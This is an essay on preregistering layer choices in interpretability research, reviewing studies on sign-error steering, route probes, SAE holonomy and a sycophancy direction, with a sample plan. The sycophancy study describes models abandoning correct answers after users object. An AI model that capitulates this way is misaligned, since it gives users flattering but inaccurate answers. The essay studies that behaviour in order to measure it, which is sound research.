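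Preregistration adds a dated record to held-out selection. Without the date, a team that dislikes its test score can choose the layer by another rule and score again, and readers will see only the last attempt. With a record dated before Robbani's patching experiment, readers would also have known which of the two p-values for the layer 11 effect to use.

A confirmation set works only once, because researchers can't use the same examples to test an idea they got from the result.

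### Where models write a wrong sign

In the largest of the four studies, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) asked which layers make a model write a minus where a plus belongs, or the reverse. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B got one sign wrong in a long, otherwise correct calculation and answered 323 instead of 83. They collected errors like this, and correct solutions for comparison, from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters working on determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts.

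The researchers used 1,000 cases for discovery. For each layer in the last quarter of the network, they measured how much the feed-forward part favoured the sign the model wrote over the opposite sign, and selected the two or three layers that favoured it most. They saved these layers in version control (software that keeps a dated history of files), with six predictions per model and a pass mark for nearly all of them. Then they scored the predictions on 2,253 new cases, after removing problems that appeared in both batches.

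To steer, they took the difference between the model's output weights for "−" and "+" and scaled it to length 1. Call this direction d. At two layers, they replaced the feed-forward output m with

m − α(m · d)d

Setting α = 1 removes whatever the layer adds along d. The main results use α = 3, which reverses that contribution and doubles its size.

The logit lens placed the decision late in all five models. Across the ten combinations of model and task, the written sign had its largest lead in the last quarter of the network in 70 to 100% of the clear errors. But steering changed 4% to 93% of the wrong minus signs.

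| Model | Determinant errors peaking late | Minus signs changed, determinants | Average push, determinants | Minus signs changed, integration | Average push, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 41% | 5.4 | 54% | 4.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 1.0 | 70% | 6.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 4% | 9.0 | 4% | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 4.5 | 93% | 20.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 24% | 7.2 or more | 40% | 7.2 |

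(The push is the average fall in the minus sign's lead over the plus sign, in the units of the model's raw scores. For Qwen on determinants, the exact figure is 8.1. All the steering results come from the new cases, and the 93% is 13 cases out of 14.)

Phi's errors peaked late more consistently than any other model's, and steering hardly changed its answers. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this failure and conclude that finding where a model makes a decision doesn't show that a researcher can change it there. Hase and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about editing facts.

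But the result depends on the outcome measure in the plan. On determinants, steering pushed Phi's scores further than any other model's, so Phi would have ranked as the most steerable model on that task if the plan had measured the push instead of the changed signs. Phi's answers stayed the same because its minus signs started with a median lead of 17.8, about twice the push. Changed signs are the right measure for someone who wants to change answers, but they are weaker evidence that Phi's late layers don't control the sign.

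A late peak may also come after the model has decided on the sign, because the logit lens detects a sign only once it is in the form that the model's final output step reads. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an earlier decision would have been visible in the middle layers, but a model could hold the decision there in a direction the lens does not detect. Even on plain subtraction problems, which the models nearly always got right, four of the five models peaked late.

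The control layers have the same limitation. Subtracting d at layers 30 and 50 of the 80-layer Llama did almost nothing, but the method removes only what a layer adds along d, and middle layers may add very little along an output direction. A vector computed from the activations at layer 50 might have worked there.

### What 23 passes out of 29 are worth

Agarwal and colleagues scored 29 predictions, of which 23 passed. One of the 23 was a steering test in Llama that they added after freezing the plan and labelled exploratory. Excluding it, 22 of the 28 confirmatory predictions passed.

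The total also depends on how demanding the pass marks were. The researchers set these separately for each model, and used lessons from earlier models for later ones. To pass the prediction about late peaks on determinants, Mistral needed 40% of its errors in the last quarter, Llama 60% and Phi 80%. Mistral passed with 52%, which would have failed in the other two. (These shares include errors with no clear peak, so they are lower than those in the table.)

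In Qwen, the researchers predicted how the activations for written minus and plus signs would differ at layers 75 and 78. The difference went in the opposite direction at both layers, and the predicted pattern appeared only at layer 79. Without a plan that fixed the layers in advance, they could have reported layer 79 and left out the other two.

In Gemma, four of the five scored predictions narrowly missed. The frozen layers were 55 and 58, but the new cases pointed to 58 and 60. To their credit, Agarwal and colleagues kept the misses on the scorecard. But their main results for Gemma use layers 58 and 60, and the paper describes this pair in one place as frozen and in another as found on the new cases. The one Gemma prediction that passed, on steering, has the same 18 changed signs as the experiment at layers 58 and 60, so they probably scored it at those layers too. Gemma's steering results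 are therefore less independent of the layer choice than the other models' results.

### When the frozen test fails

Preregistering how to choose a layer doesn't help if the method fails at every layer. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model a choice between two routes through a small symbolic map, and asked whether its activations represent the route it doesn't take. The plan listed 17 depths and used development data to choose among them, which led to index 32. That choice meant little, because the best probe at any depth scored 0.030, and guessing gives about 0.028.

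Sion ran the frozen probe once on sealed test data. It was right about both maps in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used features of the text and the model's own choice. Sion reported the test as failed, then looked for the reason in the development data. The probe couldn't reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the model represents the other route.

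Sion then redesigned the task and the probe, and found a better way to choose the layer. The first choice, layer 56, failed a positive control, a test the probe should pass. In this test, the probe had to identify the first stop on the route the model took. Sion then used new data to choose the layer by this control alone, which gave layer 40, and tested that layer on further new data. The probe scored 88.6% on the control, above the pass mark of 80%, but 52.1% on the route not taken, where guessing gives 50% (p = 0.18).

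Other researchers could copy this rule, because a layer chosen by a control can't favour either answer to the main question. But the best layer for the route taken may not be the best for the other route, so the null result, which Sion calls exploratory, mainly applies to layer 40. The paper also separates the analyses Sion thought of after seeing the data, including one on just 26 groups of maps which suggests that the model represents its chosen route better. Sion decided against a new confirmatory test because even 600 groups would have given only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the observed one.

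A prediction fixed in advance can also turn out to be backwards. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) studied holonomy, a measure of how far a pair of directions turns when carried around a small loop in activation space. Richards predicted at least 25% more holonomy in planes spanned by two active SAE features than in planes that pair an active feature with an inactive one. Across 390 text passages in Gemma 2 2B, the planes with two active features had about a quarter less. Without the fixed prediction, it would have been easy to present this result as expected.

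The study covers only the step from layer 12's output to layer 13's, so the reversal might not hold elsewhere. A later check also linked much of the variation in the gap to distortion in the measurement, and Richards leaves the cause open.

The study also shows why a plan has to name the exact site. Richards had calculated the sample size from activations before layer 12, but the SAE describes activations after it. Richards noticed the mismatch before seeing any of the experiment's data, corrected the plan using pilot passages and froze it again. The plan also covered comparisons that might prove impossible. Richards couldn't match random planes to the other two kinds of plane, so a prediction about all three was marked "undefined".

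### A pass mark and the choices around it

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that separates cases where a model drops a correct answer after the user objects from cases where it stands firm. Before using a direction, they set the criteria it had to meet, which were an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score more than two standard deviations above the average on shuffled labels.

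Seven of the eight models met the second condition, so with a significance test alone, almost all of them would have counted as having a "capitulation direction". Only the three largest models met both conditions, with scores of 0.778 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, 0.720 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.710 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

The pass mark doesn't account for picking the best layer. Each model's score comes from its best layer, but the shuffled scores it has to beat are computed one layer at a time. Aamir and Bin Adil did account for this kind of selection in their search of attention heads, where they compared the best head with the best head in shuffled data. If picking the best layer raised the Llama score by slightly more than 0.01, that model should have failed.

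Removing the direction from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reduced the share of its correct answers that it reversed, from 17.8% to 13.0%. Removal had no clear effect in Llama or in a small Qwen that had failed the test. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the margin over the pass mark predicts whether a direction matters to behaviour. Three models are too few to establish this. The small Qwen's reversal rate also fell by 2.1 points, with an interval from a 5.9-point fall to a 2.1-point rise, so the effect there could be as large as in the 7-billion-parameter model. Their plan also required the same experiment on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, but they postponed it under the plan's spending limit.

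They also list five measurement hazards. A plan that fixed only the layer would have left all of them open:

- Running the model in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic changed the verdict on about one conversation in ten.
- Counting withdrawn answers together with wrong ones reversed a comparison between two kinds of objection in one model.
- Some wordings led models to dispute the user's premise instead of reconsidering the answer, which looked like giving up the answer.
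- The software for the interventions made the 8-billion Llama repeat itself in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in the ordinary software.
- A significance threshold designed for layers worked badly for attention heads. The 7-billion Qwen's best head scored 0.840, which beat the best heads in shuffled data (0.821) but not its own threshold (0.924).

In the last case, they kept the frozen verdict as the main result and reported the alternative next to it, which is a good way to handle a rule that turns out to be faulty.

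### Searching before registering

Maziarz argues that even an ideal preregistration would not solve the replication crisis. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and results often depend on small design choices. Researchers can therefore register whichever design is likely to give a different result, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking".

Even when teams preregister a layer, they can get different results by choosing different depths. Suppose one team registers layer 7 and reports that a truth probe fails there on negated statements. A second team registers layer 16, predicts that the probe will succeed there, and finds that it does. Both teams followed their plans, and their papers seem to contradict each other only because they describe different depths. One remedy is to register a range of layers, or a prediction about the probe's performance across all layers, so that no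 team can get a new result simply by changing the depth.

Preregistration is also easier to fake here than in a clinical trial, which has no results until patients have taken the drug. Anyone with an open model and a public dataset can run a sweep in minutes, register the winning layer and then "test" it. A public registry proves when the researcher filed the plan, but not what they had already run. Researchers' own records prove less, because the owner of a version-control history can backdate entries or rewrite it. All four teams relied mainly on their own records. Sion acknowledges that the seal on the test data was procedural and would not have stopped an administrator from accessing the data.

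New confirmation data are the best protection against an undisclosed layer sweep before registration. If a colleague writes the test examples after the registration date, an earlier sweep can't have selected a layer because it happened to fit those examples. A layer that was chosen in a secret sweep and then passes on the new examples probably does work. Readers still won't know how many other layers failed, which matters if the claim is about the model as a whole.

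### Exploration, deviations and severity

Some critics think preregistration is a poor fit for exploratory research, and a lot of interpretability research is exploratory. Maziarz cites Rubin and Donkin, who argue that exploratory researchers have less reason to adjust an analysis to reach significance. That is a fair defence of a layer sweep if the paper publishes results for every layer it tested, but it is less convincing if the paper reports only one, such as layer 14.

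Predictive modelling has the same difficulty, because researchers expect to try many models. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman et al., 2023) proposes a short template for the field and examines how machine-learning researchers used it. Interpretability researchers could also register how they will choose a layer without specifying the layer itself, as Sion did.

Lakens defends preregistration by arguing that it lets readers judge a test's severity, which is roughly how likely the claim was to fail the test if it were false. Rubin replies that readers don't need to know when researchers made their decisions if the researchers can show their integrity in other ways. Rubin also argues that a plan helps readers judge severity only if it allows no deviations, while Lakens accepts deviations that make the conclusion more valid.

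The Gemma layers in the sign study show why both have a point. Layers 58 and 60 may well give a better estimate of the effect, but only the test at 55 and 58 could have gone against the researchers. Reporting both results keeps the severe test and adds the better estimate. Fixing a layer in advance doesn't by itself make a test severe. If a truth probe scores above 0.95 at every layer from 8 to 30, a registered prediction that it will beat 0.70 at layer 14 has almost no chance of failing.

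Someone also has to check that researchers follow the plan. According to a 2023 study that Maziarz cites, researchers left at least one planned hypothesis unreported in about half of preregistered psychology experiments.

### Shared guidelines for auditing

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for more of this checking across the field. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third paper found that both accounts were partly right, but that the two papers' methods made a direct comparison impossible.

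They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. An auditor could then check, for example, whether a hypothesis was preregistered or was formed after the results were known. The guidelines they sketch include running methods on null baselines and repeating activation patching with several kinds of prompt.

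A preregistration limits one team's choices in advance, while an audit can compare many teams' results afterwards. Auditing therefore answers Maziarz's objection better, because an auditor who collects the papers on layers 7 and 16 can see that they differ only in depth. An audit can't recover a sweep that nobody recorded, so auditors would still need dated plans and full curves.

Lan and colleagues respond to the objection that standards would stifle a young field by arguing that guidelines should be minimal, justified by evidence and open to revision. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. A rule to publish the candidate layers and the full curve would meet these criteria, since it doesn't restrict anyone's choice of method. Their larger proposal is untested, and the platform would need many active users, whom they haven't yet recruited.

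### A filled-in example

A team that wants to test whether a 32-layer model represents truth in a general way could register this plan:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | One linear probe can tell true statements from false ones on topics it has not seen, with or without the word "not" |
| Candidates | Layers 1 to 32, counting from 1 |
| Site | Residual stream after the layer's feed-forward part, at the final full stop, in 32-bit arithmetic |
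| Discovery data | 2,000 statements about cities, half of them negated: 1,200 to train the probes and 800 to choose the layer, with no city in both |
| Layer rule | Score each layer by the lower of its AUROCs on plain and negated statements. Of the layers within 0.01 of the best, take the middle one (the shallower of two) |
| If no layer qualifies | If no layer reaches 0.75, publish the curve, report that none qualified and stop |
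| Confirmation data | 2,000 statements about animals and chemical elements, half of them negated, which a colleague writes after the registration date |
| Outcome | AUROC at the chosen layer, separately for plain and negated statements |
| Pass mark | Confirmed if both 95% intervals lie above 0.80, refuted if either lies below it, otherwise inconclusive |
| Exploratory results | The curve over all 32 layers on the confirmation data |
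| Changes to the plan | Add a dated note, and report the result under the original plan as well |

The layer is only a setting in this plan, so a pass would support the claim about the model but not a claim that truth is located at the chosen layer. To test whether truth becomes readable around the middle of the network, the team would register a prediction about how the probe's score changes across layers. For example, it could predict that the first layer to reach 0.80 on both kinds of statement will fall between 12 and 20, whether the probe reads the full stop or an average over all tokens.
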